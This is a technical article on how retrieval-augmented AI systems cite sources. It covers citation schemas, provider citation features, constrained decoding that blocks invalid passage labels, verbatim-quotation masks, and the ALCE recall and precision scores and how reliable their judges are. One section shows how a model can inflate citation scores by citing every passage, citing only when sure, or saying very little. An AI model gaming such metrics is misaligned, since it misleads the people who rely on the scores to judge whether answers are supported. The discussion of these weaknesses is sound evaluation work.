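With a quotation, the employee doesn't have to read the whole passage, and a program has specific text to search for. However, quoting takes more tokens, and the model may not copy exactly. In LangChain's demonstration, the schema requires a "VERBATIM" quote about the speed of cheetahs. The model's quote ends with a full stop after "adaptations for speed", where the source has a comma and continues. This error is harmless, but a character-by-character comparison would reject the quote.

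An answer can include quotations without linking them to individual claims. LangChain's schema for quotations puts all of them in one list after the answer. A person can often guess from the wording which claim each quotation goes with, but the output doesn't record it.

| Form | Ties each claim to a passage? | Shows the relevant words? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers in prose | Usually, if each marker follows one claim | No | Unclear scope in long sentences |
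| One list for the whole answer | Only if the answer makes a single claim | No | Hides unsupported claims |
| List of claims | Yes | No | Depends on how the model divides the answer |
| Claims with quotations | Yes | Yes | Longer output and copying errors |

If software is going to check the claims in an answer with several claims, the developer should at least ask the model to return them as a list. Markers in prose can also work if the model reliably places one after every claim, and they are more natural for a chatbot.

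### Pointers that software replaces

A model avoids copying errors if it writes a pointer to a piece of data and software inserts the value. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023), Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues proposed this method, called SymGen. They gave the model data with named fields, such as basketball game statistics, and asked it to write text with references to those fields in place of the values.

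For the remote-work example, the company would first need to store its rules as fields. The model could then write:

```text
Staff may work remotely up to {{handbook.weekly_limit}} days a week.
```

The software looks up the field, finds "three" and copies it into the sentence, so the inserted value always matches the stored one. The employee sees ordinary prose and can click on that single word to see where it came from. In a study with human participants, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that such links can make generated text easier to verify.

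The model can still choose the wrong field. If it writes `{{memo.weekly_limit}}`, the software will insert "two". The model also still writes the words around the pointer, so it could reverse the rule by writing "at least three days a week", even if the reference is correct. The method works best with tables and databases. With ordinary prose, someone has to extract the fields first, which can introduce errors.

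### Citation features from model providers

Anthropic, Cohere and Google sell features that return citation links with the answer, so developers don't have to design their own. OpenAI says the tools it hosts, such as web search, add citations automatically.

Anthropic's feature divides the work between model and software much as SymGen does. The model writes each citation in an internal format, and Anthropic's software turns it into a position in the document and extracts the words found there. If the four remote-work passages were four plain-text documents, the first part of the response would look roughly like this:

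```json
{
  "text": "Staff may work remotely up to three days a week.",
  "citations": [
    {
      "type": "char_location",
      "cited_text": "Staff may work remotely up to three days a week.",
      "document_index": 0,
      "start_char_index": 0,
      "end_char_index": 48
    }
  ]
}
```

Anthropic doesn't charge for the quotation as output because the model doesn't write it out. Anthropic also guarantees that each citation contains a valid pointer into the supplied documents, but the model chooses which sentence to cite and may choose one that doesn't support the claim.

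Citations give character positions for plain text, page numbers for PDFs and block numbers for content the developer has divided into blocks. Numbering starts at zero for characters, blocks and documents, but at one for pages. The end of each range is one past the last item cited. A citation of page 5 alone therefore has a start of 5 and an end of 6, and an interface that displays those values unchanged would wrongly show "pages 5–6".

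Cohere's citation feature returns the start and end positions of the cited words in the answer, the words themselves and the documents cited for them. Developers can supply their own document identifiers or let the software assign labels such as `doc:0`. There are two modes for answers shown on screen as the model writes them. In "accurate" mode, the default, the model finishes the answer and then adds citations, a form of post-hoc citation. In "fast" mode, it adds citations as it writes. Cohere describes fast mode as slightly less precise about which sources are relevant. The timing of these citations shows when the model wrote them, not what led it to the words, so Cohere's statement that they appear "at the exact moment the model uses" a source is too strong.

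Google's feature for its Gemini models has had two formats. In the older one, the response contains a list of "grounding chunks", each with a web address and a title, and a list of "grounding supports". Each support gives the start and end of a stretch of the answer and the numbers of the chunks that support it. In Google's example about the 2024 European football championship, the first chunk supports characters 0 to 85 of the answer, and the first and second chunks support characters 86 to 210. In the newer format, as Google describes it, each stretch of the answer has an annotation with a web address. Google's *File search* provides similar annotations for a developer's own files.

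Google Cloud defines a chunk as a piece of evidence that "supports a claim made by the model". This describes the field's purpose and doesn't mean that the support has been checked. It is also less clear than with Anthropic how a chunk gets linked to a claim. Google says the model handles the searching, processing and citing automatically, which could mean that the model writes markers that software converts into citations, or that a separate step matches the finished sentences to web pages.

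| Feature | Cited part of the answer | Cited part of the source | Who makes the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's recommended markers | Depends on where the marker stands | Whatever unit the developer labelled | The model writes a marker, and the developer's software looks it up |
| Anthropic | A stretch of text, which may be part of a sentence | One or more sentences, or the developer's own blocks | The model writes a citation, and Anthropic's software adds the position and the quotation |
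| Cohere | A phrase or a single word | A whole document as supplied | The model, during or after the answer |
| Google Search with Gemini | A stretch of text | A web page | The model, by Google's general description |

The third column is important for checking a claim. A Google annotation can mark the exact stretch of the answer but leave the reader to search an entire web page. Cohere's citations are only as precise as the documents the developer supplies, so short passages work better than long reports.

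### Combining these features with a schema

A developer may want both a provider's citations and an answer that follows a schema. A human resources system, for example, might need one field for the weekly limit and another for the approver, each with a source.

Anthropic's server returns an error if a request turns on citations and also includes a schema for the answer. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* already included this restriction in November 2025, when the feature was in beta, and it still applies in October 2026. The stated reason is that citations must be interleaved with the text, which conflicts with a strict schema. Constrained decoding would block a citation in the middle of a field.

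Anthropic suggests a workaround. The developer leaves out the schema and asks for one line per field, with a citation for each:

```text
weekly_limit: three days
approver: manager
```

The developer's code then splits each line at the colon and attaches the citations that came with it. The code should also check that every field has a value and at least one citation, because Anthropic guarantees neither. Anthropic advises against asking for "only a JSON object" in the prompt. The request succeeds, but the answer may have few citations or none. This is more dangerous than an outright error, which a developer will notice.

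According to Google's *Structured outputs*, Gemini 3 can follow a schema while using built-in tools such as Google Search and File Search. Google's *Using Tools with Gemini API* labels this a preview feature, available only for the Gemini 3 series. With this feature, Google promises that answers based on outside data will still follow the schema, but makes no such promise about citations. In Google's sample code, the prompt is about a football tournament, and the output includes the winner, the score and the scorers but no sources.

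In *Grounding metadata (grounding_chunks/grounding_supports) empty when using structured output with google_search tool*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer reports that citations were missing when a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash answered using a schema. The developer had asked for art exhibitions in Honolulu in December 2025. The response listed the model's searches, but the chunks and supports were empty. Both fields had worked without the schema.

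A second developer, testing the same preview model in February 2026, got a different result with File Search. *File Search + Structured Output + ThinkingConfig → nil response* reports that File Search worked with a schema, but when the developer also changed the model's reasoning settings, the answer came back empty and the chunks were missing.

Two forum posts about one preview model show that two features may not both work even when combining them is permitted. The posts don't establish how Gemini behaves now, particularly since Google has changed the citation format. Anyone relying on the combination should test whether answers include the annotations, and treat an answer without them as a failure.

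The first developer got round the problem by sending two requests, one to get the citations and one to structure the answer. This works with any provider, but the model writes the answer again in the second request and may change a claim. The character positions from the first answer also won't match the new text, so the developer has to carry the source labels across some other way.

The remaining option is to leave the provider's citation feature off and put the labels in an ordinary schema, as LangChain does. The claim lists shown earlier need only such a schema, and they work with Anthropic's schema feature because the labels are just values in a field. The developer loses the quotations that Anthropic's software extracts and its guarantee of valid pointers, so needs another way to ensure that every label the model writes belongs to a real passage.

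## How can software force the model to use only valid identifiers?

A developer can tell the model which labels are valid, reject any answer that contains an invalid label and ask again, or prevent the model from writing an invalid label. In the remote-work example, the valid labels are P1 to P4, so no claim should cite P7.

### Asking and checking

The simplest method is to put the schema in the prompt and tell the model to follow it, but results vary widely. *Think Inside the JSON* (Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova, 2025) cites research in which success rates for producing correct JSON ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the task and the model.

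*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) tested nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model worked through a question in three steps. It named the entities in the question and gave each an identifier, then listed facts about them, then wrote an answer with the identifiers of the entities that supported it. The prompt included a schema for each step, which limited the length of the text and set rules for the identifiers. Identifiers had to be 3 to 31 characters long, start with a lower-case letter and contain only lower-case letters, digits and underscores. A program checked each output. If the output broke a rule, the program sent the error message back to the model, which had up to three more attempts.

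| Model | Attempts that failed | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.1% | JSON wrapped in code-block marks |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.4% | JSON wrapped in code-block marks |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | A copy of the schema instead of an answer |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% | Text over the length limit |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.6% | Identifier in the wrong form |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.3% | Identifier in the wrong form |
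| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | Text over the length limit |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.1% | Identifier in the wrong form |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.5% | Identifier in the wrong form |

All 475 of Haiku's first attempts failed because it wrapped its output in code block marks, despite an instruction not to. Software can easily strip those marks, but only 48% of all wrapped outputs passed after Verma did so, and most of the others contained text that was too long. These rates depend heavily on Verma's schemas. When he raised the length limits for Sonnet 4.6, its failure rate fell from 15.7% to 7.4%.

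Retrying eventually produced a valid output after 679 of the 704 failed first attempts. Haiku was again the exception. It used 9.36 attempts per completed question, when three would have been enough, and never finished 24 of its 166 runs. In those runs, the early error messages covered only the unreadable JSON, and the model usually received just one message about the overlong text before its attempts ran out. Every retry in the study came with an error message, so the study can't show how much the messages helped.

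Verma's program checked the form of an identifier but not whether it existed, which is the study's most important limit for citations. It rejected `888_7th_avenue` for starting with a digit, but it would have accepted a well-formed identifier that the model had made up. A rule that a label must be "P" followed by a digit has the same weakness, since it accepts P7 even if that label was never issued. The checking program needs the list of labels issued for the question, and the retry message should name the bad label and list the valid ones.

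### Blocking invalid tokens

With constrained decoding, the model can't write P7. The software turns the schema into rules that it can apply one token at a time. For a simple field, these rules can form an automaton, which is a set of states with permitted moves between them. Once the model has written `"passage": "`, the automaton is in a state that permits only "P". The next state permits only 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the one after that permits only the closing quotation mark. Nested objects and lists may need a grammar, which can also track which brackets are still open.

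Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe what happens next as a loop:

1. The software updates its state with the text written so far and works out which tokens the rules allow.
2. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
3. The software masks the other tokens, which means that it gives them a probability of zero.
4. The software picks one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the text and starts again, until the model produces the token that ends the output.

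The remaining probabilities must add up to 1 again, so the software divides each of them by their sum. If A is the set of allowed tokens and p(v) is the model's original probability for token v, the new probability is

p′(v) = p(v) / Σ p(u) for v in A, and p′(v) = 0 otherwise,

where the sum runs over every token u in A. This is called renormalising. In practice, the software usually sets the scores of blocked tokens to minus infinity before it converts scores to probabilities, which gives the same result.

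Tokens complicate the first step because they don't always match the units in the schema. A vocabulary might include "P", "P1" and a token that combines "1" with the closing quotation mark. The software has to allow every token whose characters stay on a permitted path, or it could block a valid label because the model splits it differently.

This checking can slow the model down, but the rules can also save time. When they allow only one continuation, as they do for most field names, the software can insert it without running the model. Guidance, one of the engines Geng and colleagues tested, does this, and it cut the median time per token from 15–17 milliseconds to 6–9 on five sets of schemas. Two other engines, llama.cpp and Outlines, raised it to between 27 and 47 milliseconds.

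### A new schema for each question

Software can write the schema after the search, when it knows which passages the model will receive. For the remote-work question, it would produce this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "claims": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "text": {"type": "string"},
          "passage": {
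            "type": "string",
            "enum": ["P1", "P2", "P3", "P4"]
          }
        },
        "required": ["text", "passage"],
        "additionalProperties": false
      }
    }
  },
  "required": ["claims"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The keyword `enum` sets a fixed list of permitted values. If the software retrieves six passages for the next question, it lists the identifiers P1 to P6. OpenAI promises that a model using its schema feature won't invent a value outside such a list.

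The developer could also leave P3 off the list because the memo is out of date. This would prevent the model from citing the memo, but not from reading it. The model could still write "two days" and attach P1, which is worse than an accurate citation of P3. If the company doesn't want answers based on the memo, it should keep the memo out of the model's input.

Changing the schema for every question can also cause delays. In Geng and colleagues' tests of late-2024 versions, Outlines took a median of 3.5 to 8 seconds to prepare each new schema, while Guidance took about 0.01 seconds or less. A developer with a slow engine can avoid most of the delay by always retrieving the same number of passages, so the same schema works every time.

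Some libraries build these restrictions for the developer. citeformer's *Guarantees* describes one that masks invalid citation labels in models that developers run themselves. For models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral, the library sends a schema and relies on the company to enforce it. citeformer's developers tested it with a prompt that demanded citations of [7] and [8] when only six sources existed. The model cited them every time without the restriction, but never when it was applied. The figures are self-reported, but a working mask could hardly produce any other result.

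### Where the blocked probability goes

A mask removes invented identifiers without making the model any better at choosing between real ones. Suppose the model has written "A manager must approve any days beyond that limit" and is about to cite a passage. The right identifier is P2. The model gives it a probability of 0.50, with 0.20 for P3 and 0.30 for P7. The software masks P7 and divides the other two by 0.70:

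| Identifier | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| P2, the right passage | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| P3, a real but wrong passage | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| P7, which doesn't exist | 0.30 | 0 |

Without the mask, 100 such answers would contain on average 50 right citations, 20 wrong ones that resolve and 30 that don't resolve. A simple lookup would find those 30. With the mask, the answers would contain on average 71 right citations and 29 wrong ones, and a lookup would find none of the errors. These figures are calculated, not measured, and the size of the increase depends entirely on the invented probabilities.

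The mask's value depends on what the software would otherwise do with a citation of P7. If it would show the employee a dead link, the mask clearly helps. If it would withhold the claim or search again, the mask replaces 30 detectable failures with 21 more right citations and nine more wrong ones that look valid. A developer who runs the model can keep some of the warning an invalid identifier would have given by recording how much probability the mask removed. A citation chosen after the mask removed 0.30 probably deserves a closer look than one chosen after it removed 0.001.

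Many systems always pick the most probable token, so they would cite P2 here with or without the mask. But if P7 had a probability of 0.50, P3 0.30 and P2 0.20, they would always cite P7 without the mask, and the citation would fail. With the mask, they would always cite P3, which resolves to the wrong passage.

### Letting the model cite nothing

Sometimes none of the passages support a claim, and the schema above still forces the model to name one. The developer can fix this by adding a value that means "no supporting passage":

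```json
"enum": ["P1", "P2", "P3", "P4", "none"]
```

Suppose no passage supports the claim "Staff must request extra days a week in advance", and the model gives "none" a probability of 0.60, P2 0.25 and P1 0.15. If the schema permits "none", the model chooses it in 60% of cases, and the software could then search for better passages. If the schema doesn't permit "none", the probabilities become 0.625 for P2 and 0.375 for P1, so every answer cites a passage that doesn't support the claim.

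The prompt must explain when to use "none". A mask preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the permitted values, so if the model assigns P2 a hundred times the probability of "none", adding "none" to the schema will change almost nothing.

A schema that demands at least one citation per claim, for example by setting the minimum length of each list of passages to one, prevents the model from leaving a claim uncited. citeformer offers a similar "required" policy, and its developers acknowledge that a model under this policy has to cite irrelevant passages if the search found nothing better. Under the same policy, the software also limits each sentence to 240 characters by default so that small models reach the citation, and it cuts longer sentences off in the middle of a clause.

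When a claim can cite several passages, an empty list represents the absence of a citation better than a "none" value, which would allow a contradictory answer such as `["P1", "none"]`.

### Forcing a quotation to be verbatim

The same method can stop a model from changing the words of a quotation. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for fields such as aircraft maintenance, where a paraphrased procedure may not comply with the approved manual. In 2022, DeepMind's GopherCite could already restrict its quotations to the source's words, but the 2026 version lets the model switch between its own words and quotations throughout an answer.

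The model writes freely until it produces an opening square bracket. From then on, the software allows only tokens that keep the quotation identical to a continuous stretch of text in at least one retrieved passage, or a closing bracket, which returns the model to free writing. To find the allowed tokens, the software builds a suffix tree, an index of the passages that it uses to look up what follows any sequence of tokens.

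Suppose the model has opened a bracket and copied "Staff may work remotely up to". The next word is "three" in P1 and "two" in P3, so the software allows "three", "two" and the closing bracket. It blocks "four", no matter how high a probability the model assigns to it.

Signé and colleagues tested three models with public weights on four sets of questions. They compared their method with one that only tells the model to put quotations in brackets. With instructions alone, 37% to 96% of the quotations were verbatim, depending on the model and the questions, compared with 98% to 100% with the mask. In one answer without the mask, the model quoted "anyone in the general public" from a source that contained the word "anyone" but not the rest of the phrase.

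The few remaining errors seem to come from tokenisation. The model sometimes wrote a single token such as "[S" instead of the bare bracket, and the software didn't switch modes. The mask also slowed the model down. For medical questions, which came with an average of 831 tokens of source text, answers took 6.0 to 6.6 seconds with the mask and 1.6 to 2.5 seconds without it. This delay is probably acceptable for an aircraft mechanic but annoying in a chatbot.

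The same tests give some evidence on whether models still decline to answer when their quotations are constrained. About a quarter of the questions on aeronautics and space had no answer in the source, and the prompt told the models to reply "No answer" then. The models correctly judged whether a question was answerable 80% to 88% of the time with the mask and 81% to 88% without it, so the mask did little harm. For comparison, a model that never declined would have scored 75%. These models could decline before they opened a bracket, so the result doesn't show how well they would use a "none" value inside a schema.

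A verbatim quotation can still mislead. The model could quote "A manager must approve remote days" from P2 and leave out "beyond the weekly limit", suggesting that a manager must approve every remote day. The model could also quote the outdated limit from P3 and label it P1, because the software accepts a match in any passage. To prevent this mislabeling, a developer could put the identifier before the quotation in the schema and let the model quote only from the passage it has just cited.

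### Choosing one token at a time

Masking can also push the model towards text that it would rarely write otherwise. The software checks whether the next token can lead to a valid output, but not how likely the model is to write a valid output after that token.

Suppose the model is about to quote the rule on remote work. It gives "The" a probability of 0.6 as the first word and "Staff" 0.4. The software allows both, because P4 starts with "The office is open" and P1 with "Staff may work". But after "The", the model's most likely continuation is "weekly limit is three days", which isn't in any passage. Suppose also that the continuations that match a passage have a total probability of 0.1 after "The" and 1 after "Staff".

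Step-by-step masking blocks neither first word, so their probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4. The quotation starts with "The" in 60% of cases. In those cases, the software then blocks "weekly", so the model has to either quote the office hours or close the bracket after one word.

The developer could instead let the model write whole quotations without a mask and throw away the invalid ones. This is called conditioning on validity:

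| First word | Original probability | Valid continuations | Probability of a valid quotation | Share of valid quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.46 = 0.13 |
| Staff | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.46 = 0.87 |

Now 87% of the quotations start with "Staff". A program that retried until it got a valid quotation would produce these proportions if each attempt were independent, and it would need about 2.2 attempts on average (1 / 0.46). If it returned an error message after each failure, as Verma's program did, the message would change the probabilities for the next attempt.

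The two methods give the same result for the labels P1 to P4. In the earlier example, discarding every citation of P7 would also leave P2 with 0.71 and P3 with 0.29, because a label's validity depends on the choice of a single digit. The methods can differ when a label is several tokens long or when the mask covers whole sentences.

Geng and colleagues illustrate the problem with a field that accepts only digits. A model about to write "89,000" can't write the comma, so it might continue with a zero and end up with "890000". This example is also hypothetical. Researchers disagree about whether masking harms a model's reasoning in practice.

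### When the guarantee doesn't hold

Few engines can enforce every rule in JSON Schema, the standard language for such schemas. Geng and colleagues collected almost 10,000 schemas from real software and used them to test six engines, including those of OpenAI and Google. According to the engines' documentation in late 2024, all six could enforce a fixed list of values, which is all the remote-work schema needs for its identifiers. Only three could enforce a minimum or maximum number of items in a list, and none could forbid duplicates. A developer who wanted one to three different passages per claim would have had to check that separately.

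These details differ between providers and change as companies update their products. For example, Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* lists limits on numbers and text length as unsupported. Length limits caused many of the failures in Verma's study, so a developer who switched to this feature would still need to check text length afterwards.

Engines differ in how they handle rules they can't enforce. Geng and colleagues ran four engines on an official set of JSON Schema tests, which covered 43 features after they removed some unsuitable tests. Guidance rejected at least one schema for 25 of these features but allowed forbidden output for only one. XGrammar rejected schemas for only three features but allowed forbidden output for 38. A rejected schema is inconvenient, but the developer finds out immediately. If an engine accepts a list of labels and then fails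 to enforce it, the first sign may be a citation of P7 in a real answer. Developers should therefore keep the lookup even when they use a mask, since comparing a label with a short list takes very little computation.

An output can also end too early. OpenAI guarantees a match with the schema only if the model finishes its answer and doesn't refuse the request. A mask ensures that each token can be part of a valid output, but the model may reach its maximum length before it gets to the end. The employee's answer might stop here:

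```text
{"claims": [{"text": "Staff may work remotely up to three days a week.", "pas
```

An ordinary JSON parser will reject truncated output. A more lenient one might repair the brackets and keep the claim without its citation, so the software should check why the model stopped before attempting a repair. OpenAI's response includes a field that gives the reason.

Software needs to check for refusals separately. If OpenAI's model declines a request for safety reasons, OpenAI returns the refusal in a separate field instead of fitting it to the schema. Software that only checks for a list of claims would find none and might tell the employee that the company has no rule on remote work.

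## Which checks can a program run on a structured citation?

Suppose the assistant answers the remote-work question with three claims, and the software receives them as a list:

| | Claim | Cited passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff may work remotely up to three days a week. | P1, P4 |
| 2 | A manager must approve any days beyond that limit. | P2 |
| 3 | The same rules apply to contractors. | P2 |

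P1 contains the three-day rule, P2 the approval rule and P4 the office hours. No passage mentions contractors, so claim 3 has no support. Software can run six checks on the list before the employee sees the answer:

| Check | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output parse? | Parser and schema validator | Exact |
| Does the identifier exist in this request? | Lookup in the list of issued labels | Exact |
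| May this employee see the passage? | Lookup of access rights | Exact, if the rights are up to date |
| Does the quotation occur in the passage? | Text comparison | Exact, once the developer decides which differences to ignore |
| Does the passage support the claim? | A model or a person | Judgement |
| Does every claim that needs a citation have one? | Search for empty lists, plus a decision on which claims need a citation | Partly judgement |

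### Checks with an exact answer

A program can use a parser and a schema validator to check that the citation is well formed and matches the schema. It can then look up the cited label among those issued for this request, since "P2" may have referred to a different passage for the employee's previous question.

A company's search index may contain documents that only some staff are allowed to read. If an employee asks about pay and the software retrieves a confidential salary review, a program can check the finished citation and remove it, but the model may already have put a figure from the review into the answer. The developer should therefore apply access rights during the search, so that the model receives only passages the employee is allowed to read. A second check of access rights is useful when someone reopens an old answer, because their rights may have changed.

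To check a quotation, the software searches for it in the cited passage. The comparison should ignore stray line breaks and split words, which often appear in text from PDFs, or it will reject good quotations. It should still count short words, because leaving out "not" can reverse the meaning. The developer should also set a minimum length for quotations, because matching a single word like "days", which occurs in P1, P2 and P3, proves very little.

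Claim 3 could pass all four checks. The output parses, P2 exists, the employee is allowed to read it, and the model could quote "A manager must approve remote days" word for word.

### A closed-world policy

Bhavsar, Ereifej and Gurusami (2025), in *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval*, describe an assistant for photonics, the engineering of devices that use light. Its citation policy is "closed-world", meaning that an answer may cite only evidence the system retrieved in the current session. The software enforces the policy in five steps:

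1. Give each source a standard identifier, based on its DOI, ISBN or web address.
2. Match each citation in the draft answer to one of these identifiers.
3. Reject any citation whose identifier isn't in the session's evidence table.
4. Produce a table that links each claim to the stretches of text supporting it.
5. Release the answer with its references, or abstain.

If a check fails, the system either goes back once to an earlier stage or abstains.

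Bhavsar and colleagues call the pipeline deterministic. That fits the third step, but in the fourth, someone or something must judge whether the citation supports the claim, which a lookup can't do. The policy also restricts only what the model may cite. The prompt for the final answer lets the model use both the retrieved context and its "own expertise", so the answer can still contain claims from memory.

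The system answered 71.7% of 60 test questions and abstained on the rest. Its answers matched the meaning of the reference answers 85% of the time and contradicted them 3% of the time, compared with 77% and 20% for a plain call to a GPT model. Its answers took an average of 55 seconds, compared with 16 for the plain call. The plain call received only about 313 tokens of input, too few to hold the retrieved passages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the citation checks. Bhavsar and colleagues say the pipeline reduced fabricated references, but they don't report a rate.

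### Which claims need a citation?

A program can easily find a claim with an empty list of passages, but it is harder to decide whether the sentence needs a source. "I'm happy to help", for example, does not. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) expect a citation for every sentence, because they found that almost all the sentences models write contain information. This rule is simple, but it penalises polite openings that have nothing to cite.

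A developer could instead let the model mark sentences that need no source. The model might then exempt the claims it can't support, so a person should at least review a sample of the exemptions.

Statements about missing information are hard to check too. "The documents don't mention contractors" is true and useful, but no single passage supports it. A judge has to read all four passages to check it, and even then the search may have missed a fifth that mentions them.

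### Citation recall and precision

Gao and colleagues turned these questions into two scores for ALCE, their benchmark for answers with citations. Both scores rely on TRUE, a natural language inference (NLI) model trained to predict whether one text follows from another. Its output, φ(passages, claim), is 1 if the model predicts that the claim follows from the passages, and 0 otherwise.

**Citation recall** measures how many of an answer's claims are fully supported by their citations. A claim scores 1 if it cites at least one passage and φ(all its cited passages joined, claim) = 1, and 0 otherwise. The answer's recall is the average over its claims. ALCE treats each sentence as one claim.

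**Citation precision** measures how many citations are useful. A citation is irrelevant if two conditions both hold:

- The cited passage doesn't support the claim by itself: φ(this passage, claim) = 0.
- The claim's other cited passages support it without this one: φ(the other passages, claim) = 1.

A citation scores 1 if its claim has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant. Otherwise it scores 0. The answer's precision is the average score of its citations.

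Applied to the remote-work answer, these definitions give:

| Citation | Recall of the claim | Supports it alone? | Do the others suffice? | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1, P1 | 1 | Yes | No | 1 |
| Claim 1, P4 | 1 | No | Yes | 0 |
| Claim 2, P2 | 1 | Yes | No others | 1 |
| Claim 3, P2 | 0 | No | No others | 0 |

Recall is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 2/3, and precision is (1 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 2/4. Researchers often combine the two in a citation F1 score, which *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) defines as their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In this example, the F1 score is 0.57.

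The definition of precision permits some redundancy. If two editions of the handbook contained the three-day rule, the model could cite both and each citation would score 1. Gao and colleagues allow this because people often cite several sources for important claims, such as medical advice.

The check works less well for a passage that supports only part of a sentence. Suppose a staff FAQ contains both the three-day rule and the approval rule, and the model writes one sentence with both rules, citing the FAQ and P2. The FAQ supports the whole sentence and P2 supports only the second half, so P2 counts as irrelevant, although a careful author might well cite it. *ALiiCE* (2024) gives a similar case and proposes splitting sentences into smaller claims before scoring them.

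### How to score well with a poor answer

A model can raise its recall by citing every passage that might be relevant. If it had cited only P4 for claim 1, the claim would have scored 0 for recall. Adding P1 and P2 as a precaution would have raised that score to 1, although two of the three citations would have been irrelevant and counted against precision. The model can also raise its precision by citing only when it is sure, but this can leave many claims uncited. An answer with ten claims and a single correct citation has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1.

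An answer can maximise both recall and precision by saying very little. For example, "Staff may work remotely up to three days a week [P1]" scores perfectly on both but does not answer the employee's question about approval.

A system can also get a high citation score by copying a source. Gao and colleagues used the top-ranked passage as the answer and cited that passage, first in full and then cut to its first two sentences. Both versions had almost perfect citation scores. The full passage did badly on fluency because it was much longer than a human answer, and the two-sentence version did badly on correctness because it left out too much. Developers should therefore report citation scores together with a measure of whether the answer is correct and complete.

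Developers can also accidentally inflate the scores by using the same judge to choose answers and to grade them. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, automatic recall rose from 75.3% to 83.9%, but recall as judged by people rose only from 74.7% to 79.3%. About half of the apparent gain came from choosing answers that the automatic judge scored too highly.

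### How reliable are judges of support?

In the same evaluation, TRUE's decisions matched people's 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% of the time on precision. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision.

When most claims are supported, software that deletes every claim flagged by a judge with 85% accuracy can remove more supported claims than unsupported ones. Suppose 10 of 100 claims lack support, and the judge is right 85% of the time about both kinds of claim. On average, it will flag 8.5 of the unsupported claims and 13.5 of the 90 supported ones.

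*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison. TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, runs shared tests in which many teams' systems answer the same questions. Human judges and GPT-4o graded almost 11,000 pairs of a sentence and a cited passage, from 45 sets of answers to 36 questions. They graded whether each passage gave its sentence full, partial or no support.

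For 22 questions, the human graders worked without seeing GPT-4o's grades, and the two sets of grades matched 56% of the time. Given how often each side used each grade, chance alone would produce about 34% agreement, so kappa is roughly 0.33. For the other 14 questions, the human graders saw GPT-4o's grade first, and agreement rose to 72%, perhaps partly because they deferred to it.

GPT-4o graded more leniently than people did, giving "no support" to 18% of the pairs, while people working from scratch gave it to 35%. But the human grades weren't always right. Thakur and colleagues asked another person to grade 537 of the disagreements from scratch. Among those from the first 22 questions, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original human judge 31% of the time. In one case, the original judge had chosen "no support" for an answer stating that Taylor Swift and Joe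 Jonas were both 19 when they dated, even though the passage gave both ages as 19.

Thakur and colleagues conclude that language models could replace human judges. Their evidence is good for comparing systems, since GPT-4o and the human judges ranked them similarly, with a rank correlation above 0.79. I would be more cautious about letting such a judge delete claims unsupervised, because errors on individual sentences can average out over a benchmark but not for an employee who reads one answer.

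A smaller judge model may be enough for some tasks. Ispas, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, use compressed models with public weights, partly so that companies can avoid sending sensitive data to an outside provider. One model splits the answer into simple statements and marks each as pass or fail. Software then extracts these labels with text-matching rules or has a model put them into a schema, and calculates the share of passes. Because the judge's verdict is model output, the software should check that it parses and that every statement has a label.

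In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) call two- or three-way support labels a "suboptimal proxy" for citation quality because such labels depend only on the cited source. Their method also considers the question, the rest of the answer and the other retrieved passages. This could catch the outdated two-day limit in P3, because a judge that also reads P1 might notice that the passages disagree. Xu and colleagues report that their automatic scores correlate strongly with human ratings on their own benchmark.

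### Hard cases

Partial support caused much of the disagreement in the TREC study, and a stricter scale doesn't remove the problem. For example, the sentence "Staff may work remotely up to three days a week, including Fridays", with a citation to P1, gets a recall of 0 under ALCE and half a point on TREC's scale. Splitting the sentence into two claims is usually better, because one then passes and the other fails. In an example from Ispas and colleagues, "Albert Einstein was born in Barcelona Spain, 1879" becomes three statements, one each for the country, the city and the year, and only the year is right.

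Some claims need two passages. For example, "A manager must approve remote days beyond three a week" needs both P1 and P2. ALCE handles this correctly by joining the passages. The claim has a recall of 1, and neither citation is irrelevant because removing either one breaks the support. But *ALiiCE* points out that several long passages can exceed what an NLI model can process, which may cut off the evidence.

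To save money, the TREC judges read only the first passage cited for each sentence. In the remote-work answer, they would have read P1 for claim 1 but not P4. The answer would have scored 2/3 for both precision and recall, and the judges would have missed the pointless citation of the office hours.

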